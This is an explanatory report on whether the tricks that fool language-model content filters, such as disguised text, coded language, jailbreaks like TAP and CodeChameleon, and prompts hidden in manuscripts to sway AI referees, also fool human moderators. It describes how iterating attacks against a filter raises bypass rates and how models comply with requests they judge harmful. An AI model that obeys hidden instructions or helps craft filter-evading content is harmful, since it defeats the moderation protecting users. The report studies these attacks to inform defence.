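# Do the tricks that fool language model filters also fool human content moderators?

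## What counts as fooling a filter or a moderator

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, an advertisement or a request to a chatbot breaks a written rule, and acting on the decision. Social media companies moderate to keep scams, threats and illegal material off their services, and AI companies do it to stop their models from helping with crimes. For years, people made the harder decisions while simpler software caught spam and obvious abuse. Large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, now make many of the harder decisions too.

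People try to get around content rules by misspelling banned words, talking in code, or claiming permission they don't have. Researchers have shown at length that these tricks can work on language models, but they have studied much less often whether the same tricks work on people. This matters because companies often have human moderators back up the software, assuming they will catch what it misses.

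In this report, a filter is an automated system, usually a language model, that decides whether content or a request breaks a written rule. A moderator is a person who makes the same decision. "Reviewer" means either one.

### Three things called a filter

The word "filter" covers three rather different systems. In one, a company trains its chat model to refuse certain requests. When a user asks for help with a fraud, the model itself declines, without a separate program checking anything.

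Another kind of filter is a separate classifier, often called a guard. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act and lists guards separately from safety training. An input guard screens the user's message before the chat model answers, and an output guard screens the answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a recent guard, a compact model that labels both the message and the answer as safe or unsafe and can list the categories of rule they violate.

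The third is a general language model that reads a platform's written policy and applies it to posts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. Someone then has to choose the probability at which the platform acts. According to Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works from a supplied policy and explains its decision. Turk also warns that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what the model does.

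Guards and policy-reading models overlap, since the Nemotron guard also accepts a custom policy. The difference between these two and trained refusal matters more. They only have to label content, whereas a chat model trained to refuse has to decide what to do next, and most of its training pushes it towards being helpful.

### The people who moderate

Moderators are employees, contractors or volunteers. Volunteers run many online communities. Contractors do much of the routine work for the largest platforms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has paid firms such as Accenture to supply them. Employees tend to make the decisions with the largest consequences. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, its expert teams set the policies, check how well the models perform, and make the final decision when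 a user appeals a disabled account.

Moderation is shifting quickly from people to language models. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta had that year handed about half of its human review requests to language models, and that human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 relayed the figures in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Whether the change has improved moderation is disputed. Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Those percentages are averages, and a reviewer that does better on average can still be much easier to trick.

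### Misses, false alarms and being fooled

A reviewer can err by passing content that breaks the rules (a miss) or by treating acceptable content as rule-breaking (a false alarm). If a platform lowers the probability of violation at which it acts, it will have fewer misses but more false alarms.

Being fooled is narrower than being wrong. A trick fools a reviewer when the reviewer reaches a decision that the rule's authors would reject, and reaches it because of the trick. Both halves of that definition do some work, because they exclude three things that look similar from outside:

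- An ordinary slip. A moderator near the end of a shift passes a plainly worded threat. The decision is wrong, but nobody tricked anyone.
- A dispute about the rule. Some groups use slurs against themselves as a way of reclaiming them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models on this kind of language, points out that Google's ShieldGemma works from a hate speech policy that mentions racial slurs explicitly, which leaves reclaimed uses ambiguous. A filter that flags such a post may be following its policy to the letter, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the policy is right.
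- A bribed reviewer. A moderator who takes money to restore a banned account knows perfectly well what the rule requires.

The hardest part in practice is telling whether a reviewer missed an item because of the trick. If a moderator passes a disguised threat, the disguise may have worked, or the moderator might have passed the same threat in plain words. A single decision isn't enough to tell which, so the useful measure is the trick effect, which is a reviewer's miss rate on tricked items minus its miss rate on the same items without the trick.

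Suppose a filter misses 5% of plain rule-breaking posts and 60% of the same posts in disguise, while moderators miss 20% of the plain posts and 25% of the disguised ones. The trick adds 55 percentage points to the filter's miss rate but only 5 to the moderators', even though moderators miss more of the plain posts. Someone who didn't subtract the miss rate for plain posts would conclude that the trick fools moderators 25% of the time, when they would have missed most of those posts without the disguise.

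Moderators can miss more rule-breaking posts overall than the filter, even though the disguise affects them less. If a share s of those posts is disguised, the filter misses 5 + 55s percent of the total and the moderators miss 20 + 5s percent. The two rates are equal at s = 0.3, so the moderators miss fewer posts only when more than 30% are disguised.

A trick effect means little without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags everything has a trick effect of zero but is useless. The effect is also harder to measure in people than in software. A filter can process both versions of a post, but a person who has read the plain version will probably recognise the disguised one, so an experimenter has to give the versions to different people and compare averages.

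### Complying and judging

Most of the evidence that language models are easy to trick comes from jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A 90% jailbreak success rate does not imply a 90% miss rate in moderation, mainly because a chat model is asked to help, whereas a moderator is asked to judge.

The same model can perform very differently when classifying requests and when answering them. In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 jailbroken requests twice, once to answer and once to classify as harmful or not. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, classified all 500 as harmful but resisted only 21% of them when it had to answer. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, a smaller Qwen model identified 84% as harmful and resisted 8%.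 Every request in these comparisons was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%, and the classification figures may overstate how well the models recognize harm. Across four jailbreak methods, Llama-3.1-8B judged a request harmful but answered it anyway in 21% of cases, and in another 15% it did the reverse, failing to recognize the harm but still giving a safe answer.

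Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found a similar split without elaborate jailbreaks, by asking models either to identify a harm or to help commit it. Five open-weight models did both in 79% of model-scenario pairs about surveillance, but in 4% of those about human trafficking. Newer commercial models helped with harmful requests much less often, with averages across all seven subjects ranging from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1.

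Some evidence helps explain why a model may judge a request harmful but still comply with it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate internal signals for "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" in two small open models. A jailbreak that gives the model a rule-free persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. One that rewords the request suppressed the harm signal, and one that hides the request in computer code suppressed both. Similarly, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the parts of a model that produce harmful answers and left its ability to detect harm largely intact.

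If that picture is right, only some jailbreaks should worry a platform that uses a language model to judge posts. A persona that stops a chat model from refusing requests is of little use against a model that has no request to refuse. Rewording and code are more likely to work because they hide the harm itself.

The way researchers count jailbreaks is a further problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that a "success rate" usually counts goals reached, often after many attempts. One method they examine took 392 answers per request and counted a success if at least one worked. By that count, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, left the wording unchanged, and sampled Llama 2's answers to each 50 times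 at a setting that makes them more random. This "succeeded" on 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the untricked requests had already worked 31% to 52% of the time on a single try, partly because some were harmless, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. The trick effect subtracts that baseline.

An attacker can argue with a chat model, see the reply and try again, but a moderator usually sees a finished post and seldom talks with its author. It is therefore not obvious how tricks that depend on a long conversation would work on a moderator.

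### Jailbreaks against the whole pipeline

Companies usually run chat models with separate safety filters, which may stop a jailbreak that gets past the model. Xin, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026, first released in December 2025). They merged five existing collections into 417 distinct harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran ten jailbreak methods against seven chat models and checked the requests, and in most cases the answers, with six filters. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

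Without a filter, TAP, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, got a harmful answer from the open model Mistral-7B 98% of the time. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 28% of the TAP attempts on that model, Meta's Llama Guard 8%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, 1%. These pass rates include attempts that Mistral-7B refused anyway, so the success rate with a filter in place can't be higher than the pass rate.

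The study's main finding, that at least one filter detects nearly every jailbreak, is weaker than it sounds because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless request as well as every harmful one. The finding still holds without PromptGuard because o3 let through at most 9% of any attack, though it also flagged 14% of harmless requests.

The published detection rates also give a rough estimate of how each trick affects detection. This estimate uses only the filters' checks on requests. The table compares plain harmful requests with two jailbreaks, CodeChameleon and Adaptive. CodeChameleon hides the request in a programming task, and Adaptive can add a string of nonsense characters. The ranges cover the seven target models.

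| Filter | Misses, plain | Misses, CodeChameleon | Trick effect | Misses, Adaptive | Trick effect | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 23% | 90–99% | +67 to +76 | 0–24% | −23 to +1 | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 4% | 44–65% | +40 to +61 | 0–10% | −4 to +6 | 6% |
| o3 | 1% | 1–3% | 0 to +2 | 0% | −1 | 14% |

Jailbreak success is a poor guide to the trick effect. The Adaptive jailbreak beat GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but it made the requests easier for OpenAI's filter to catch. The filter flagged all of them, compared with 77% of the plain requests. CodeChameleon beat GPT-4 Turbo only 54% of the time, yet OpenAI's filter missed nearly all of the requests it disguised.

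Individual table cells may be unreliable, because a few of the published figures are arithmetically impossible. For example, one filter supposedly catches 97% of answers against one attack but passes 86% of items. The large differences between filters are easier to trust.

The jailbreaks in the main test also weren't designed to get past the filters. When Xin and colleagues let TAP check each attempt against OpenAI's filter and revise it, TAP's success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The average number of rounds rose from about 2 to 3.4. A filter that misses few known tricks therefore gives weak protection against someone who can test new attempts on it.

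No moderators took part in the study. The researchers say many of the jailbroken requests are also easy to spot by eye, and they print examples, but they did not measure how easily people spot them.

### Four possible outcomes

Once filters and moderators each have a trick effect, any trick falls into one of four places.

| | Filter fooled | Filter not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators fooled | Fools both | Fools only people |
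| Moderators not fooled | Fools only the filter | Fools neither |

The borders between these categories are a matter of degree. The disguise in the invented example, with an effect of 55 points on the filter and 5 on the moderators, belongs under "fools only the filter" for most purposes, though 5 points is still a lot of posts when there are millions. A trick's category can also change with the filter, since CodeChameleon fools Llama Guard badly but o3 hardly at all.

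If a trick fools only the filter, that is the best argument for having a person check the filter's decisions. If it fools only people, that is an argument for letting the filter's decision stand, which platforms are less used to hearing. If it fools both, a second reviewer may still help, as long as the first and second tend to miss different items.

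## How often human moderators are wrong without any trick

To measure how much a trick affects moderators, we need to know how often they miss rule-breaking content without any trick. Large platforms don't routinely publish that figure. The available evidence comes from interviews, one company's comparison of people with models, Reddit's moderation logs and data on appeals.

### Under 20 seconds per item

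Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral researcher, interviewed social media moderators in India and, through screen sharing, watched some of them work. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), the moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, that leaves about 19 seconds to look at each item, apply a long and often confidential set of guidelines, and decide. The items came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, so moderators often lacked local knowledge.

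Moderators coped by taking the quick cases first and leaving the complicated ones, so some harmful posts stayed up. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators tended to choose removal. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words, because this was quicker than judging for themselves. Interviews like these help explain why moderators make mistakes but can't measure how often.

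Some moderators have much more time. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff in 2020 at a mid-sized chat platform they call FanBase. Established moderators there had to handle 500 user reports a week, or about one every five minutes in a 40-hour week. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion, and they had to get one before deleting a very large chat room.

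The time moderators needed also varied a lot. One could recognize gore in about two seconds, while reports of extremism were much more complicated. A team discussed election misinformation for an hour or two without really settling the question. A fixed target of 19 seconds would be more than enough for gore but far too short for a case like that.

### Accuracy with more time

People can be very accurate when they have time and the question is clear. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on brand safety, the task of finding videos that advertisers don't want next to their ads. The 1,500 videos came from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and were divided equally between three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's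 content. The human reviewers watched the first 60 seconds of each video, or all of it if it was shorter.

The table shows precision (the share of flagged videos that belonged in the category) and recall (the share of videos in the category that the reviewer caught). The miss rate is 1 minus recall. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

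| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The other two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2, had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.86. Llama was the most expensive model at $459.

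People were clearly better overall because they raised fewer false alarms. Of the videos they flagged, 2% were fine, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, all six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. People missed 3% of the videos they should have caught, slightly more than Gemini's 2%. One human reviewer passed a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter that every model caught.

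I would not read too much into the 0.98, because the comparison favours people.

The human score measures how often a senior colleague agreed with a sample of the reviewers' decisions. The models had to match labels from the same reviewers, so a debatable video could easily count against a model but not against a person. Levi and colleagues also work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services. Much stronger models have since appeared.

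### Disagreement over unclear rules

It is fairly easy to settle whether a video features alcohol, but moderators often disagree about less clear-cut questions, such as whether a comment is trolling, however long they look. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities over the five years ending in November 2022. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it, such as one removing a comment and another restoring it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

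Some of these disagreements involved bots, which the researchers counted as moderators. Many of the bots worked from simple keyword lists. One removed a comment containing "entrenched" because its list of banned transgender topics included "tren". By the study's count, 54% of the disputed actions were in cases involving only people, which would be 7.3% of all actions. However, the study also reports that 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a person, which is hard to reconcile with the 54% figure.

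The true rate of disagreement among human moderators could be higher than measured, because a comment that only one moderator looked at counted as undisputed even if a colleague would have decided differently. It could also be lower, because moderators sometimes remove a whole discussion temporarily and then restore it, which can look like a dispute when nobody disagreed.

Moderators disagreed more about some kinds of rule than others. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, and harassment was also more common among disputes. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting rules. They have to guess what a user intended to identify trolling, and more time won't necessarily help them guess correctly.

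Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, along with each community's description and rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove". Guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed with each other.

The model was barely better than guessing on the cases that divided people, and it wasn't good at the others either. It was given only the comment, without the surrounding conversation, which may explain some of its mistakes. The researchers also treated the last action in each case as correct, although when two moderators disagree, the one who acts last isn't necessarily right.

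### What platforms report about accuracy

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports must cover the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. The law does not require the same for human decisions.

Even the figures for automated systems are hard to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standardized reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Most of the eight platforms reported near-perfect scores, but Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 and YouTube 0.0015 for user content. Taken literally, YouTube's figure means that its automated systems missed 99.85% of violations, yet YouTube also reported an accuracy of 98.9%.

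Both figures can be true if violations are rare. If YouTube calculated them on the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, and a system that approved everything would also have been 98.9% accurate. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here for measuring missed violations.

Definitions may also change between reports. TikTok (2025) reported a 99.2% accuracy rate for the first half of 2025, but its standardized report for the second half gave 91.8%. It seems unlikely that its moderation got that much worse so quickly.

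Researchers can't easily work out the human error rate from the EU's database of individual decisions either. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports described extensive automation.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) lists average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake. These figures include human decisions, but Meta doesn't separate people's mistakes from those made by software. Precision also doesn't count violating posts that were never removed.

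These figures are themselves based on human judgement. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the people who label a sample of removed content sometimes get it wrong, so Meta may use two people and a third to break ties. Changes in training can also change the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in several kinds of violating content largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and ran its reviews.

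### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals provide far more data. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Users choose which decisions to appeal, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions.

The percentages below cover Facebook in the first half of 2025 and come from the counts in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

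| Reason for removal | Automated | Users appealed | Reversed, of appeals | Reversed, of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All removals | 81% | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

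Facebook reversed 94% of appealed cybersecurity removals but only 12% of appealed hateful conduct removals. Users rarely appealed cybersecurity removals, though, so reversals made up the same share of all removals in each category, 2.5%. These percentages are approximate because some appeals concern removals from an earlier period.

The last column isn't an error rate either, because many users don't appeal wrongful removals and the second review can be wrong too. Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The first two rows are still useful because automation made few of those removals. They suggest that Facebook reverses about 3% to 4% of removals in areas where people make most of the decisions.

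Misses, where moderators leave up a post that breaks the rules, are more relevant to tricks than wrongful removals are. A user has to report a post before anyone can appeal a decision to leave it up. Facebook received 1.94 million complaints from users who had reported ordinary posts and disagreed with the outcome, and it removed the content in 10% of these cases.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, found far more mistakes in the cases it saw. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of the more than 2,100 cases it reviewed about content left up, and in 52% of nearly 600 about removed content. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have unusually strong, or at least contentious, cases.

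The centre also decided 7,378 disputes in the user's favour without seeing the content, because the platform hadn't supplied it. Including these would raise the overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but the centre couldn't judge whether the original decisions in these cases were right.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers tended to stop searching an image too soon to find one.

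Later experiments by Wolfe and other colleagues suggested that when targets are rare, people become more willing to say that nothing is there, rather than worse at seeing the targets. As a result, they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped to correct this.

Rule-breaking content is much more common in a moderator's queue than on the platform as a whole, because software and users pick out suspicious posts first. Overall, it is rare on the largest platforms. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated the prevalence of adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% and of violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%.

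Facebook's data give a rough idea of how common violations are in a moderation queue. In the first half of 2025, users submitted about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, all of which Meta says it reviewed manually. About 19% led to a removal for breaking Facebook's policies. That is closer to the experiment's 10% condition, where the miss rate was 16%, than to the 1% condition. But a moderator may still see a particular kind of violation very rarely, even in a queue with many violations overall.

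The 16% figure isn't a reliable estimate of moderators' miss rate, because reading a post is a different task from searching an image. There is some evidence that rarity matters for written material too. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people process 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person received only three attacks at that rate, so the study can't measure an individual's miss rate very precisely.

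### Flooding people and models

An adversary can make this worse by adding items to the queue. If a moderator with 1,500 items gets 500 more in the same shift, the time for each falls from 19 seconds to about 14. The adversary doesn't need to disguise anything, and the extra items don't need to break a rule. Moderators who take quick cases first will also leave more of the slow ones unfinished.

Making violations seem rare takes more effort. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 items break the rules. An adversary would have to add 13,500 harmless items to cut the share of violations from 10% to 1%, and all of them would have to reach moderators. For most adversaries, using up moderators' time is probably the easier way to cause misses.

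False reports can put harmless content into a queue. Meta limits their effect by applying its original manual decision to duplicate notices. This helps when many people report the same post, but not when they report thousands of different ones.

Long shifts also tire moderators. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. Moderating is more varied than watching a pointer but also more distressing, so moderators' accuracy may decline by a different amount.

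Filters don't get tired, so one that processes each post separately should treat the thousandth post the same as the first, even after a run of harmless posts. Extra volume mostly costs money. In the brand-safety comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents per video, compared with 65 cents for a person.

Rarity can still make a filter miss more violations, because it affects how platforms set the filter. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 violations, and a filter wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts. It will produce about 20,000 false alarms and catch at most 1,000 violations. The platform will probably adjust the filter to flag fewer posts, which means it will miss more violations. This resembles what happened to the volunteers looking for tools, except that the platform chooses the trade-off and can change it at any time.

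The length of a post is a more serious problem for models than the number of posts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 75% of questions correctly when the relevant document came first, but about 54% when it was in the middle. Newer models are much better at finding a passage in a long text, and answering questions isn't the same as moderating. Still, a violation buried in a long post could be harder for a filter to catch than the same violation on its own.

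Sometimes a reviewer misses a violation because it comes after the part of the video they watch. Levi and colleagues showed both the people and the models at most the first 60 seconds of each video, so neither could have caught anything that appeared later.

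## Disguised and coded content

A reviewer can also see a violation and fail to recognize it. Sometimes the content is disguised, meaning the poster has altered its form so that a reader or a machine won't recognize it. The poster may instead use coded language, ordinary-looking words that have a rule-breaking meaning for people who know the code.

People and filters process a post differently, so a disguise that fools one may not fool the other. A code can fool both, because understanding it takes knowledge that a moderator can lack as easily as a filter.

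### Tokens and the visible page

A person reading a post sees shapes on a screen, while a language model receives numbers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model works from the order of these numbers and what it learned in training about which tokens go together.

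A common word is often a single token, but an unusual spelling of it may be split into several tokens that rarely occur together. A human reader may hardly notice the difference. Training data contains many typing errors, and models handle most of them, but they have to infer from fragments a word that a reader recognizes as a whole.

Layout creates a bigger gap, because people and software can get different messages from the same post. Someone looking at a restaurant menu can tell from the size and position of the words which lines are headings and which price belongs to which dish. Software that extracts the text keeps the words but may lose most of the arrangement. A file can also hold text that software extracts but that never appears on the visible page.

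### Readable to people, missed by filters

Two studies from 2026 found that people can recognize disguised harmful text that filters miss. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026), people recognized more than 86% of a set of disguised harmful texts, while moderation systems detected less than 1%. In *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), seven leading language models acting as filters passed an average of 80.3% of disguised harmful posts in readable form. People judged 81.3% of 438 sampled posts that had passed a filter to be still harmful.

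The 86% was measured under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues recruited 370 adults online, 250 of them for the recognition test, and did not look for people with moderation experience. The participants knew that the study was about harmful language. Every text in the test contained harmful language, so the low-prevalence effect couldn't lower their score. They had roughly 33 to 48 seconds per question, about twice as long as the moderators in India had. The researchers had also kept only the disguises that earlier participants found easiest to read.

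In two further surveys, every text was harmless and people wrongly reported harmful content only about 3% of the time, so the participants weren't simply calling everything harmful. In the main test, people also had to type out the harmful words they had seen, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. Some people who claimed to have recognized everything had found only a word or two, and some who claimed partial recognition had copied out the whole phrase.

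The figure of "less than 1%" for the filters is probably a little too low. In the researchers' breakdown by length of text, Microsoft's Azure filter detected up to about 4%. This hardly affects the comparison, because moderators could recognize half as many of the texts as the participants did and still catch ten times as many as Azure.

Simpler disguises worked much less well against a capable model. Yang and colleagues also tried three older methods that alter letters or words, and only 8% to 10% of the posts got past OpenAI's GPT-4o. With each method, about 62% got past the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma. The similar rates suggest that the disguises added very little and that ShieldGemma would have missed most of those posts in plain form too.

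Jian and colleagues' 80.3% figure combines the filter's decision with a readability score from another language model, which was given the original post alongside the disguised one. When people checked the 438 posts, they found 84% of those with a high readability score still harmful, and 77% of those with a low score. The researchers treat 80.3% as a conservative lower bound on what people would recognize, which seems too strong. If only 84% of the posts behind that figure are recognizable, the confirmed share is about 67%. It would reach 80% only if about 86% of the remaining posts also got past the filter, which is possible but not safe to assume.

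Two thirds would still be a very high miss rate. A more serious limitation is that the people checking the posts had to say whether each one still conveyed its original harmful meaning, so, unlike a moderator, they presumably knew what that meaning was.

The study's source material provides better evidence about people. Jian and colleagues started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms, all of which had escaped moderation until users reported them. Two professional moderators independently wrote down what each post meant, and a third checked the result. Ordinary users had therefore noticed something wrong with every post, and professionals could explain what it was. Nobody knows how many disguised posts went unreported because users didn't recognize them.

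The leading models could read many of these posts too. Jian and colleagues list the ten groups of posts on which the filters eventually did worst. In those groups, the filters passed between 0% and 33% of the posts as people originally wrote them, and between 86% and 94% after repeated attempts against each filter. The TAP jailbreak also improved once it could test its attempts on the filter.

The filters also had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. A stricter instruction might have caught more of the posts but also raised more false alarms, which the study didn't measure. All the posts were in Chinese, on platforms where disguised writing is especially common, so the rates may not apply to other languages.

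Disguised and coded content gives a platform a good reason to employ human moderators, as long as they get to see it. When a filter passes a post with high confidence, the platform has no reason to send that post to a moderator.

### Instructions that only a machine reads

Text that software extracts but people don't see has caused trouble in academic publishing. Journals and conferences ask other researchers, called referees, to judge a manuscript before accepting it, and some referees now use a language model for part of the job. In 2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found 17 manuscripts with hidden instructions for these models to be positive or leave out criticism, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

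Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, raised the count of manuscripts with hidden prompts to 18. All were on arXiv, a server popular with computer scientists, and the same searches of four other servers found none. Eighteen is a minimum, because authors can delete the prompt once the referees have finished. One author defended the practice as a test of referees who misuse AI. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction would work just as well as a test, and the hidden ones all favoured the author.

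Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The model receives the referee's request and the manuscript as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow instructions in either. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts it with an older attack in which someone enters a database command where a website expects data such as a name. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely because a database can keep commands and data apart.

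A language model does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark untrusted text as data, but David C argues that these measures only reduce the risk and that a complete fix may never exist.

How much they reduce it varies widely between models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models referee 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction to be positive. Each model judged both versions of the same papers, which is the comparison needed to measure a trick's effect. The table gives the share of papers whose score rose with the instruction, among those the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without it.

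| Model | Version date | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 79% | 74% | 76% |

The newest model in the table is one of the easiest to sway, so a platform can't assume that an update will solve the problem. The results also depend on the set-up. GPT-4o mini nearly always raised its score for one conference, but did so only about a quarter of the time for another.

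Some of the smaller percentages may be noise, because Li and colleagues counted scores that rose but not scores that fell. The models differ more clearly in large increases. The instruction led GPT-5.4 to raise fewer than 2% of the low-scored papers to 8 or above, but led Gemini 3 Flash to raise about two thirds.

The referee's prompt may also matter. In Lin's informal test, the concealed instructions had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. A filter that answers a narrow question, such as whether a post breaks a particular rule, might likewise be harder to divert than a model that gives an overall opinion. These experiments all concern research papers, so they don't show whether this is true.

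Authors can also influence an AI referee without instructing it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes experiments in which paraphrasing an abstract raised the score while preserving the meaning. Human referees may well prefer a better-written abstract too, so they probably differ less from AI referees in their response to paraphrasing than in their response to a concealed instruction.

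### Why a person would not obey

Li and colleagues didn't give the altered papers to human referees, who would have seen nothing unusual in them. Even a person who did see the hidden instruction would be unlikely to follow it.

Moderators know that the rules come from the platform and the post comes from a user. A line in the post telling them to approve it has no authority over them, and it suggests that the user has something to hide. This is roughly the separation between sources that language models lack. Impersonation could still fool moderators if an instruction seems to come from their employer.

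A referee who sees a hidden instruction may hold it against the paper instead of obeying it, though the evidence here is a single case. The organizers of NeurIPS 2026 had concealed instructions in papers to catch referees who used AI against the rules. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one referee, the computer scientist Sören Auer, saw the text because he converts some of his files into another format. He assumed that the paper's authors had inserted it and at first rejected the paper, but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it online.

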